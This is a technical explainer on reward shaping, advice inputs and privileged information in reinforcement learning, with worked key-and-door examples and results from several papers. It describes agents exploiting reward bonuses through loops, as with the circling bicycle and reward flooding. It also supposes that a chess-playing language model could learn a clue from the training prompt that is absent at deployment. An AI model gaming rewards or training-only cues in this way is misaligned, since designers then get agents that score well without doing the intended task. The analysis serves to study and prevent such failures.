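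To correct the greedy rule, the agent adds the potential back and takes the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This restores the values of 0.9 for opening the door and 0.729 for dropping the key. The agent therefore has to use this kind of advice in both the reward and the choice of action.

Look-back advice needs no such correction, because the remaining term, −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, depends only on the previous state and action, which the agent's current choice cannot change. However, the reward for an action depends on how the agent reached the state, which makes the estimates noisier.

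### Potentials that change during training

An advisor may revise its judgement while the agent learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here Φ_t is the potential function when the agent is in state s, and Φ_{t+1} is the potential function when it arrives in s′. The terms still cancel because the program subtracts exactly the potential it added one step earlier.

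The cancellation fails if the program uses the wrong version of the potential. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 3, and the agent earns 2.7 by picking it up. The advisor then lowers this potential to 1. If the agent drops the key and the program subtracts the new value, the agent loses only 0.9 after discounting and has gained 1.8 from a pointless detour. If the program subtracts the old value of 3, the agent loses 2.7 after discounting and the detour sums to 0.

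Müller and Kudenko note that shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values when the potentials change during learning, so a revision can affect learning long after the start. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on something outside the environment, such as the agent's own estimates, the theorem's guarantee applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to the original task.

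### The flaw in dynamic potential-based advice

Many advisors find it easier to say which actions deserve a reward than to assign potentials. Translating those rewards into potentials can also lose information. If an advisor recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, an agent that follows the advice from one state to the next earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0, ignoring discounting. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to solve this with a method that would accept any reward from the advisor and still leave the best policy unchanged.

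In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, the program learns the potential as a second table of action values. It trains this table on the advisor's reward R with the sign reversed, so that on average Φ(s, a) settles at −R(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R(s, a)

The left side is the look-ahead shaping reward, so the agent ends up receiving the advisor's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that only −Φ₀(s, a) remains after the cancellation, where Φ₀ is the starting value of the potential. If the table starts at 0, this term is also 0, and the agent would not need the corrected greedy rule.

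They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with an advisor that rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal. When the agent received these rewards directly, its performance got worse over time because it found a loop that let it collect them forever. With the new method, it learned much faster than an agent without advice. In the cart-and-pole task, the method also beat three other kinds of shaping.

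The two parts of the claim are hard to reconcile. If the shaping reward becomes equal to the advisor's reward, the agent eventually learns from the sum of the task's reward and the advisor's, and the best policy for that sum can differ from the best policy for the task's reward alone.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the calculation. Harutyunyan and colleagues had summed the shaping rewards from the first step of training, which leaves −Φ₀. But an action value counts only rewards from the current step t onwards, and summing the shaping rewards from there leaves −Φ_t(s, a), the potential at that step. Starting the table at 0 makes this offset zero only on the first step, and the offset grows as the program learns the advisor's rewards.

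For example, suppose a bad advisor rewards dropping the key, and the potential for that action has fallen to −1 while the potential for opening the door is still 0. The shaped value of dropping the key is then 0.729 + 1 = 1.729, compared with 0.9 for opening the door. The agent therefore prefers to drop the key, and more experience does not correct this preference.

Behboudian and colleagues showed the failure on a 2-by-2 grid with an advisor that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method never settled on the best policy, even when they started with random moves half of the time. When the agents added the current potential Φ_t back before choosing an action, they found the best policy.

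With this correction, however, agents with a helpful advisor learned more slowly on the same grid than agents with no advisor. The potential added back should match the potential at the time the agent learned its estimate, but it can change in between. Suppose the agent learned its estimate for a recommended action when the potential was −0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −0.6, adding it back makes the result 0.2 too low. Steady approval keeps pushing the potential down, so the correction keeps undervaluing the actions that the advisor recommends. PIES avoids this problem by keeping the advice out of the reward.

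### Limiting a bonus with the agent's own estimates

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) also starts from an arbitrary bonus but does not convert it into a potential. The method keeps separate value estimates for the task's reward and for the bonus, and uses the first to determine whether an action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour. If the action is worse, the method lowers the bonus until the action's total value is slightly below that of the usual behaviour. Otherwise, it raises the bonus where necessary so that the total is at least as high.

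Suppose the agent holds the key, has correct value estimates for the task, and expects no later bonuses. Opening the door is worth 0.9 and dropping the key 0.729. If an advisor offers a bonus of 0.5 for dropping the key, the method reduces it to just under 0.171. Dropping the key is then worth just under 0.9, so the agent has more reason to try it but still prefers opening the door.

Earlier corrections by the same group took back all the bonuses by the end of the episode. According to Bahrpeyma, those corrections did no better than no bonus at all in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long episodes and rare rewards, while the newer method kept the benefit of the bonuses. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. It also depends on the agent's estimates, which are least reliable early in training, so a harmful bonus can get through undetected at that stage.

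### What breaks the guarantee in practice

The most common mistake is to give a final state a potential other than 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) addresses this problem, which arises because the agent can influence where an episode ends. Suppose the open door in the key-and-door task also led to a pit that ended the episode without a reward, and the designer gave the pit a potential of 2 because it is close to the goal. If the agent fell into the pit on the third step, its shaping rewards would add up to 0.729 × 2 = 1.46, more than the 0.81 for reaching the goal.

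Some designers deliberately keep nonzero final potentials. When final potentials are 0, all episodes that end without reaching the goal have the same return, whether or not the agent came close. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials so that the agent continues to favour promising areas. This speeds up learning, but the best policy may change.

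Following the rule can also have side effects. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports some found with PPO on 9-by-9 grids. A wall or a strip of lava with a single opening separated the agent from the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, based on either the straight-line distance or the shortest path around obstacles. Each result below is the success rate averaged over all of training and across ten runs.

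| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot with lava. When agents trained without shaping failed there, it was mostly because they ran out of time before finding the opening. The straight-line potential did not help there, although it also leaves the best policy unchanged. Neither potential improved on an agent that could already solve the task.

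Shaping also made agents enter the lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. Because final states have a potential of 0 and all other states have negative potentials, any ending earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, stepping into lava earns 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, ending in lava and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, so lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet. With a physical robot, such early mistakes could be expensive.

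When an episode reaches its time limit, the designer must decide whether to treat the last state as terminal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep that state's potential, so a remainder of γ^T Φ(s_T) stays in the return. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, this remainder is at most 4% of the largest potential, but with a limit of 20 steps it would be up to 82%. Müller and Kudenko treat the last state as terminal and set its potential to 0. This removes the remainder but can reward the agent for being in a certain place when time runs out, as it does on their grid.

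Partial observability alone does not invalidate the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The potentials cancel along every path, whatever the agent sees, so shaping changes the returns of all its possible policies equally. Learning can still become harder, because the critic has to predict a return that includes −Φ(s), which can depend on parts of the map that the agent cannot see.

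This may be why three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, the wall and the smaller view never learned the task. Those agents went round in loops until time ran out. Another possible cause was the small reward that negative potentials give for standing still, which is (1 − γ) times the size of the potential on every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar turned this reward into a penalty by adding 1 to all potentials except the final ones, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

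Off-policy agents have a further problem when the potential changes, because they store old experience together with its rewards and learn from it again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of handling this:

- The program can keep the old shaping rewards. The potentials then still cancel along the original path, but the agent learns from a mixture of rewards based on different potentials.
- It can recalculate both terms with the current potential. Each version is then valid shaping, but the agent faces a new learning problem after every revision.
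- It can recalculate only the potential of the state the agent reached. The terms then no longer cancel, and the guarantee is lost.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a system that learns its potential from a model that judges images and keeps improving that potential during training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to guarantee that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description which kind of recalculation the system uses, and argues that neither the second nor the third kind would be enough to support that claim. PPO avoids the problem of stored rewards because it discards its experience after each round of updates, but the values its critic has to learn still shift when the potential changes.

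Many PPO programs also divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. If this divisor changes between the step that credits a potential and the step that subtracts it, the two no longer cancel exactly. Large shaping rewards can increase the divisor, which shrinks the task's own reward. Where the size of the shaping reward matters, Bahrpeyma suggests tracking shaping and task rewards separately and considering a separate divisor for each.

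## Reward bonuses that can change what the agent learns

Advisors often give plain bonuses instead of potentials, because it is easier to name an event that deserves a reward than to rate every state. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most reward shaping in practice uses plain bonuses for intermediate goals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. These bonuses can change which policy is best.

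### When collecting the bonus beats reaching the goal

Suppose the key-and-door agent earns 0.2 every time it picks up the key. If it then opens the door and steps onto the goal, its return is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. It could instead pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again for ever. Each pickup comes two steps after the last one, so each bonus counts for 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the one before:

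0.2 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.05

The loop has the higher return, so the best policy never opens the door. For a bonus of size b, the loop wins if

b / 0.19 > b + 0.81

Multiplying both sides by 0.19 and collecting the terms in b gives 0.81b > 0.1539, or b > 0.19. For other discount factors, the threshold is (1 − γ²) times the reward for the goal. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the threshold is only about 0.02.

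The threshold also depends on how quickly the agent can repeat the rewarded event. If the designer rewarded every attempt to open the door, the agent could collect a bonus on every step, and with γ at 0.9 the threshold would fall from 0.19 to about 0.09.

The problem remains under a time limit. With a bonus of 0.2, dropping the key once, picking it up again and then going to the goal earns 1.018, slightly more than going straight there. An agent that observes the time remaining earns the most reward by repeating the loop and reaching the goal just before the limit. Its success rate would still be 100%, so the designer would have to check episode lengths to notice the loop.

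Even a bonus below the threshold can delay learning. An untrained agent without the key picks it up on one step in four, but solves the task in three steps only once in 64 attempts, so it may settle into the loop before it ever finds the goal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of such a loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

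If the goal is far away, each lap of such a circle takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to it and then the same distance back. The agent was rewarded for the first half of the lap and not penalized for the second. A potential would have removed this advantage by penalizing the agent for riding away.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write bonuses like these as code, an approach that two systems from 2024 made well known. Eureka had GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots, tested hundreds of candidates in parallel and used the results to produce better ones. Text2Reward generated reward programs from a task description and a compact description of the environment.

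A language model can write reward code, provide a numerical reward directly, or provide preferences for training a separate reward model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues. Direct numerical rewards missed important distinctions in complex environments, and reward code needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. Training a reward model on preferences was the most effective method, but the resulting model still sometimes rewarded unwanted behaviour.

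Wang and colleagues studied why reward programs fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write reward programs for nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, and trained agents with PPO. In one condition, they used the model's first program. In another, they trained an agent on it for 500 episodes, ran automatic checks and asked the model to revise the program, up to three times. The table gives success rates on six of the grid tasks over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

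| Task | No shaping | First program | Revised program | Human-designed bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Door Key, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key Corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock Pickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Lava Gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four Rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The rewards helped most in tasks with clear intermediate goals, such as fetching a key. In Lava Gap and Four Rooms, where the agent mainly has to navigate, it did worse with every kind of shaping than with no shaping.

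The first programs varied widely in quality, which their average doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on 8×8 Door Key, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 percentage points if they varied only the random seed and 47.5 points if they varied only the reward program. A designer who asks for one program may therefore get one that nearly always works or one that hardly ever does.

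Wang and colleagues found two common types of failure. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards on many steps add up until they outweigh the reward for the task. One program for 8×8 Door Key gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With γ at 0.99, as in these experiments, an agent that moves forward on every other step collects a discounted total of about 1 from this bonus.

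In the second type, the program misrepresents the environment. For example, it may treat the code for "turn left" as a direction of movement. More rarely, the bonus is too small to guide the agent.

The automatic checks look for symptoms of these failures. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the check warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without solving the task. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak.

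In one run, the first program gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each only once. It also gave 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key in front of a closed door. In the small key-and-door task with γ at 0.99, that last reward would total 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 for an agent that collected it forever, slightly more than the 0.99 for opening the door and stepping onto the goal. The agent in the experiment succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. After the language model removed the reward for holding the key and added one for exploring new parts of the map, the success rate rose to 67%. The final program reached 99% after full training.

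The evidence that the diagnosis itself produced the gains is weaker. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, the revised programs reached 68.6% on 8×8 Door Key and 11.5% on Key Corridor. A general list of common failures, without a diagnosis of the current program, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full diagnosis did better still, but ten runs were too few to rule out chance as the reason.

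Wang and colleagues then put the warnings and a complete description of the environment into the first request. They repeated the test with Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision raised Opus 5's success rate from 84.2% to 99.9% on Key Corridor, but lowered Haiku's from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A better first request may therefore provide much of the benefit of revision.

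The checks can also do harm. The simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. After every trial, the check reported reward hacking, which means that the agent exploits an unintended shortcut in the reward. In response, the language model removed useful parts of its program.

### Capped and expiring bonuses for a network defender

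*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a small bonus for taking actions that a language model suggests, rather than letting the model write the whole reward. The agent defends a simulated network of 13 computers, called hosts, against an attacker who already controls one of them and tries to spread. In each 100-step episode, the environment penalises the agent for compromised hosts and for disrupting normal services.

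PPO collects experience in batches of 2,048 steps. After the first 20 batches, the program queries Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once every ten batches. It shows the model up to 20 recent situations in which the attacker took over a new host, starting with those that reduced the reward most and with at most three per host. The model recommends an action for each host, such as analysing it, removing the attacker's access or restoring the host to a clean state.

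The agent never has to follow the recommendation. If it chooses the recommended action when that host is newly compromised, the program adds 0.01 to the stored reward for that step. For related actions, it adds between 0.0015 and 0.005. Recommendations expire after a fixed number of batches, and the program stops using the language model when training ends.

Martinez and colleagues compared this with PPO without shaping and with potential-based shaping, in which the potential was lower when the compromised hosts were more important and the compromise more severe. The scores below are averages after 300,000 training steps, and scores closer to zero are better. The two networks come from the first and second CAGE challenges, a series of cyber-defence competitions.

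| Network and attacker | Language-model bonuses | No shaping | Best potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, direct attack | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| First, searching attack | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| Second, direct attack | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| Second, searching attack | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The bonuses also sped up learning. Against the direct attack on the second network, the agent with bonuses scored −61.3 after 100,000 steps, compared with −89.7 without shaping. But the language model may not account for all of this improvement. When its latest answer omits a newly compromised host, a fixed rule in the program gives the full bonus for restoring that host. The experiments did not test this rule without the language model. In a related cyber-defence task, Tholl and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus for agreeing with a trained teacher.

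### How much damage can a small bonus do?

The damage a wrong suggestion can do depends on B, the largest total bonus the agent can collect in an episode. Martinez and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because a suggestion cannot override the agent's action or add more than 0.01 to a single reward. Their argument holds for each step, but the agent can earn the bonus on many steps.

If no bonus is negative, any policy that becomes the best because of the bonuses must earn at least as much in total as the original best policy. Only bonuses can make up for a lower task return, so the new policy's task return is at most B below the original's. In the key-and-door loop, the agent collects 1.05 in bonuses and gives up 0.81 in task return.

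In the network task, B is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 per episode, or 0.63 with discounting. This is small compared with scores between −10 and −30, so the argument is reasonably sound there, but it depends on the short episodes and large penalties. With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, the same cap allows a total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which is the entire reward for the goal in the key-and-door task. The comparison also assumes that bonuses and scores use the same units. If the program rescales the task's rewards before adding the bonus, 0.01 could represent a larger amount in the task's original units.

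In principle, the agent could earn the same bonus repeatedly by restoring a host and letting the attacker back in, because the host would then count as newly compromised again. This would increase its total reward only if the bonus exceeded the penalties from each round, which is unlikely when the penalties are large.

The bound applies only to the best policy under the changed reward, so it doesn't cover what the agent does during training. A wrong suggestion can remain active until it expires or a later answer replaces it. If the agent trains on only one copy of the simulator, ten batches contain about 200 episodes, and the same mistake could influence all of them. Martinez and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong suggestions, so we don't know from their results how quickly an agent would recover.

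### What each remedy leaves unprotected

Designers can limit the harm from a bonus in several ways.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each bonus | one bonus outweighing the task | many small bonuses add up |
| Expiry | old advice staying in force | the agent learns from bad advice before it expires |
| One-time milestones | repeated collection of the same bonus | the agent makes detours to reach milestones |
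| Decay to zero | a permanent change in the reward | the agent forms habits that it is slow to unlearn |
| Conversion to a potential | a change in the best policy | a bad potential slows learning |

Letting a suggestion expire removes its influence only if nothing replaces it. In the network defender, permanent bonuses of 0.001 for restoring a host and 0.0005 for removing the attacker's access replace the expired recommendations. The bonuses are tiny, but because of them the agent never trains on the task's reward alone.

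A one-time milestone bonus stops the key-and-door loop because picking up the key again earns nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the room also had an open window through which the agent could reach the goal in two steps, for a return of 0.9. With a single bonus of 0.2 for the key, picking up the key first and then using the window gives a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01, so the agent takes an extra step to get a key it does not need.

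Milestones also require memory of what the agent has already done. The program records whether the agent has received the bonus, but the room looks the same before the first pickup and after the agent has dropped the key. An agent that sees only the room cannot tell whether the next pickup will earn 0.2 or nothing, which makes its value estimates less accurate.

Decay works quickly when the bonus is only slightly too large. If a repeatable bonus of 0.2 shrinks steadily to zero, it falls below the threshold of 0.19 after 5% of the decay period. A bonus of 1 takes 81% of the period. By then the agent may rarely try the door, and removing the bonus does not make up for the experience it missed. PIES, by Behboudian and colleagues, keeps the fading advice out of the reward, so the agent's value estimates never include the bonus.

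Converting a bonus to a potential gives the strongest protection, because picking up the key and dropping it again then earns nothing overall. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model to compare pairs of images from the environment and choose the one closer to the goal. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, trained a network on such choices and used its output as the reward, so mistakes could teach the agent the wrong task. The newer system turns the output into a potential between 0 and 0.9 and sets it to 0 in final states. Reaching a goal worth 1 therefore still earns at least 0.1 after the program subtracts the previous potential.

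Mistakes should now only slow the agent's learning, so the system can use small, cheap models. Its developers report faster learning on simulated robot-arm and kitchen tasks.

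## Input augmentation: adding the advisor's knowledge to what the agent observes

The agent sees an extra input before it acts, whereas it receives a reward-shaping bonus only afterward. The extra input doesn't change the agent's rewards or available actions.

Designers usually encode a recommended action as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that action's position and 0s elsewhere. If the key-and-door actions are ordered pick up, drop, open and step, the advice to open the door is (0, 0, 1, 0). A single number from 1 to 4 would carry the same information but imply an order among the actions that does not exist. Other inputs describe the state, such as a flag for whether the agent holds the right key, or facts from a knowledge graph encoded as numbers. An input can also be a waypoint to move towards or a subgoal to achieve next. If the agent is a language model, the advice can be text in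 its prompt.

### Learning what the input means

Nothing in the learning algorithm connects a 1 in third place with opening the door. An untrained agent chooses actions at random, regardless of what the vector contains. If it happens to open the door when the third entry is 1 and then reaches the goal, the update strengthens the link between that entry and that action. With enough successes, the agent can learn to take the action the vector indicates, a rule that works in every state. This saves a lot of experience in a large task, but in the key-and-door task, which has three states, the agent could learn the three correct actions about as quickly as it could learn the rule.

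The agent also learns from the reward whether to rely on the input. Following useless advice brings no extra reward, so the agent has no incentive to continue. Scrambling the input tests whether the agent has learned to use it, because an agent that ignores the input will behave the same.

### When an extra input can raise the best return

If the designer computes the new input from what the agent has already observed, the best achievable return stays the same, because for any policy that uses the new input, another policy can compute that input from the observations and choose the same actions. For example, if the agent can see the key in its hand, a flag for holding the key leaves the best return at 0.81, though it may make the best policy easier to learn.

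An input that carries hidden information can raise the best return the agent can achieve. Information is hidden if the agent can neither observe it nor infer it from what it remembers. For example, a flag that records whether the agent has already collected a one-time bonus gives new information to an agent without memory. An extra input never lowers the best achievable return, because the agent can always ignore it.

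Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, each with a probability of 0.5, and the agent can't see which. Without help, every policy succeeds half the time. An advisor then names a door and is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each policy finds the prize with this signal, and how often it does if the signal changes after training.

| Policy | Signal right 80% of the time | Signal random | Signal reversed |
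|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the same door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the door the advisor names | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Open the other door | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An agent trained with the good signal learns the second policy and reaches a success rate of 0.8. If the signal then becomes random, the agent's success rate falls to 0.5. If the signal is reversed, the rate falls to 0.2, well below that of an agent that never had an advisor. The agent keeps following the signal because it is no longer learning. If the signal had been reversed from the start, the agent could have learned to open the other door and reached 0.8.

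An agent takes longer to learn from a weak advisor. If the advisor is right only 55% of the time, the agent needs about 55 times as many attempts to tell, with the same confidence, that following the advice beats doing the opposite.

An agent can also learn when to overrule the advisor. For example, it might hear a noise that indicates the left door is correct with a probability of 0.9, while the advisor names the right door. The odds in favour of the left door are then 9 to 1 from the noise and 1 to 4 from the advice. If the two sources err independently, multiplying these gives odds of 9 to 4, so the agent should still open the left door.

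### Advice distillation: learning from a coach and then doing without one

A policy that relies on a person's advice is of little use once the person has left. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) developed a method that uses advice as an input during training and produces a policy that works without it.

In the first phase, called grounding, the agent learns what the advice means. It practises simple tasks with the advice in its observation, and the coach rewards it for following the advice as well as for completing the task. Following an instruction such as "go north" is much easier than solving a maze, so grounding can be quick. In the second phase, called improvement, the coach guides the agent through a new task. The program records the agent's observations and actions, removes the advice from the observations and trains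 a second policy to imitate the actions.

Watkins and colleagues tested this in three environments.

| Environment | Task | Advice on every step | Less frequent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | find, move and unlock objects on a grid | next action | location to reach; subgoal in words |
| Point Maze | steer a point through a maze | exact direction | compass direction; waypoint |
| Ant | walk a four-legged robot through a maze | exact direction | compass direction; waypoint |

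Less frequent advice saves the coach effort, but an agent has a harder time learning to follow it from rewards. The team therefore used a simple kind of advice, directions, to teach a more complex kind, waypoints. An agent that already understands directions follows them through a task while the program records the waypoints a coach would have given. A new policy then learns to produce the same actions from the waypoints.

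The format of the advice mattered even when the information was the same. Agents learned far more easily from a waypoint's position relative to their own than from its map coordinates, although they could have converted one to the other by subtraction.

To compare how much supervision each method needs, Watkins and colleagues counted every piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit. In Point Maze, with the grounding phase included, the best form of advice needed one eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than one twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. The savings made up for the units used in grounding after four new mazes. The measure favours sparse advice where a program can compute rewards automatically, because it counts each reward as if a person had to provide it.

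The final policy imitates an advised agent, so it performs worse when that agent misunderstands the advice. In two of the Ant mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning failed at first but became nearly perfect after a million units of supervision, while advice distillation levelled off below that. Watkins and colleagues note that an agent may fail to learn what advice means if something else in the scene gives the same cue. For example, if every instruction to open a door comes when a door is in front of the agent, it can learn to react to the door instead of the instruction.

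Researchers also personally coached agents for 30 minutes at a time. In Ant, where a person can't easily demonstrate how to move the legs, the coached agent did about as well as one that had received 3,000 more units of scripted reward. In BabyAI, coaching did slightly worse than demonstrations. These results are tentative because each condition had only two or three runs.

A project page also titled *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* reports an independent test of switching from one kind of advice to another. Late in the grounding phase, when the agent received directions as advice, its average reward was 0.080. When the team switched to waypoints and started a new policy, as in the original method, the reward dropped to 0.005 and was still below 0.007 after 400 more rounds. The team then kept the old policy and trained a separate network to translate waypoints into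 directions. The reward still fell to 0.010 at first, but recovered to 0.038. A technical problem ended training with the original method early, so it might have caught up with more training. The team also objects to calling the advice "rich", because most of it consists of two numbers.

### Hidden information that only the training program sees

The exact position of every object is available in a simulator but not from a robot's camera. Information that is available only during training is called privileged. A policy that took it as an input would fail once the input was gone, so a designer can instead give it to the critic, which is not used after training.

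Suppose the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and the agent opens a door at random. A critic that observes where the prize is predicts a return of 1 when it is on the left and 0.5 when it is on the right. The advantage of opening the left door is then 2 − 1 = 1 or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which averages 0.25. A critic that can't observe the prize always predicts 0.75, so the advantages are 1.25 and −0.75, which also average 0.25. With either critic, the agent learns to open the left door every time, for an average return of 1. That is the best possible return for an agent that can't observe the prize, so the privileged critic makes the updates less noisy but doesn't raise the best return.

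Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that their method can give the critic any privileged signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. In their experiments, a well-chosen part of the hidden state sometimes worked better than all of it.

Another option is to train a teacher with the privileged information and have a student imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes this approach in robotics and autonomous driving, where the teacher may use a simulator's hidden state or sensors too expensive for the final product. The student can lose a lot of reward if it cannot infer what the teacher knows. In the same two-door problem, the teacher always opens the correct door. The student sees the same thing whichever door is correct and can only learn the average of the teacher's choices, so it opens each door half the time and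 earns 0.75 instead of 1.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses this example and another in which the student can find out what it needs to know. In the second example, the prize is worth 1 behind either door, and listening first reveals where it is but lowers the return by 0.1. The best student policy is to listen and then open the correct door, for a return of 0.9. The teacher never listens because it already knows where the prize is, so a student that copies it has to guess and gets 0.5 on average. The student in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) faces a similar problem, because it has to work out a hidden goal from its own history while its teacher can see the goal.

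Li, Xie and Lu keep the teacher's policy close to one the student can imitate. The teacher learns from rewards for a short time, the student imitates it, and the program then moves the teacher's policy back to the student's. In the problem with unequal prizes, the left prize is worth more, so a few updates push the teacher more strongly towards the left door when the prize is there than towards the right door when it is not. The student copies the average of the teacher's behaviour in the two cases, which now slightly favours the left door. Repeating the cycle leads the student to the best policy.

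They also tested the method on simulated robots whose observations lacked joint velocities and contained noise. The method's two main versions generally did best, followed by PPO with a privileged critic. Methods with a separately trained privileged teacher did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. On 15 tasks that required memory, such as card games, a privileged critic helped PPO less than it had with the robots.

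### Listing the allowed moves in a prompt

For a language model, a list of allowed actions can go in the prompt instead of being enforced by changing the logits. In *VAM* (verbalized action masking), the prompt contains a chess position, all legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and the model is penalized for answering with a move that isn't on the allowed list. Because the list is part of the prompt, the model's answers come from the same policy that the update assumes, which avoids the mismatch of naive masking.

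The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *VAM* uses the list of allowed moves to make the answers more varied. The model gives eight answers, and a chess engine scores each move. If none is the engine's top-rated move, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds in total. The model learns from all the rounds.

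On 10,000 chess puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with *VAM* did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. Models trained with *VAM* also made better moves in full games. The ordinary GRPO models saw the legal moves too, so the gain came from removing moves already tried, not from listing the legal ones. Training on a fixed set of positions gave better puzzle results, while training on positions from games against an engine gave better play in full games.

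The shrinking list also contains a clue. The program repeats the question only if the model has missed the engine's top move, so in later rounds that move must still be on the list. A model could learn to use this clue, which it won't have in a game without an engine.

### Hints during training that disappear afterwards

Prompts can also contain hints about how to solve a problem. In GRPO, if the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

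1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, this is 7.7% when p is 0.01 and 99% when p is 0.5. A hint that lets the model solve a hard problem about half the time therefore gives it much more to learn from.

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own hints from a reference solution. Their method, SAGE, adds a hint only when all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, and gives a more detailed hint if the model fails again. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of training problems that the model never solved fell from 40% to 30%.

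The program also has to include the hint when it computes the update. Generating answers with the hint but computing the update without it is the prompt version of naive masking. When Liao and colleagues did this, the average score fell from 59.2 to 56.5.

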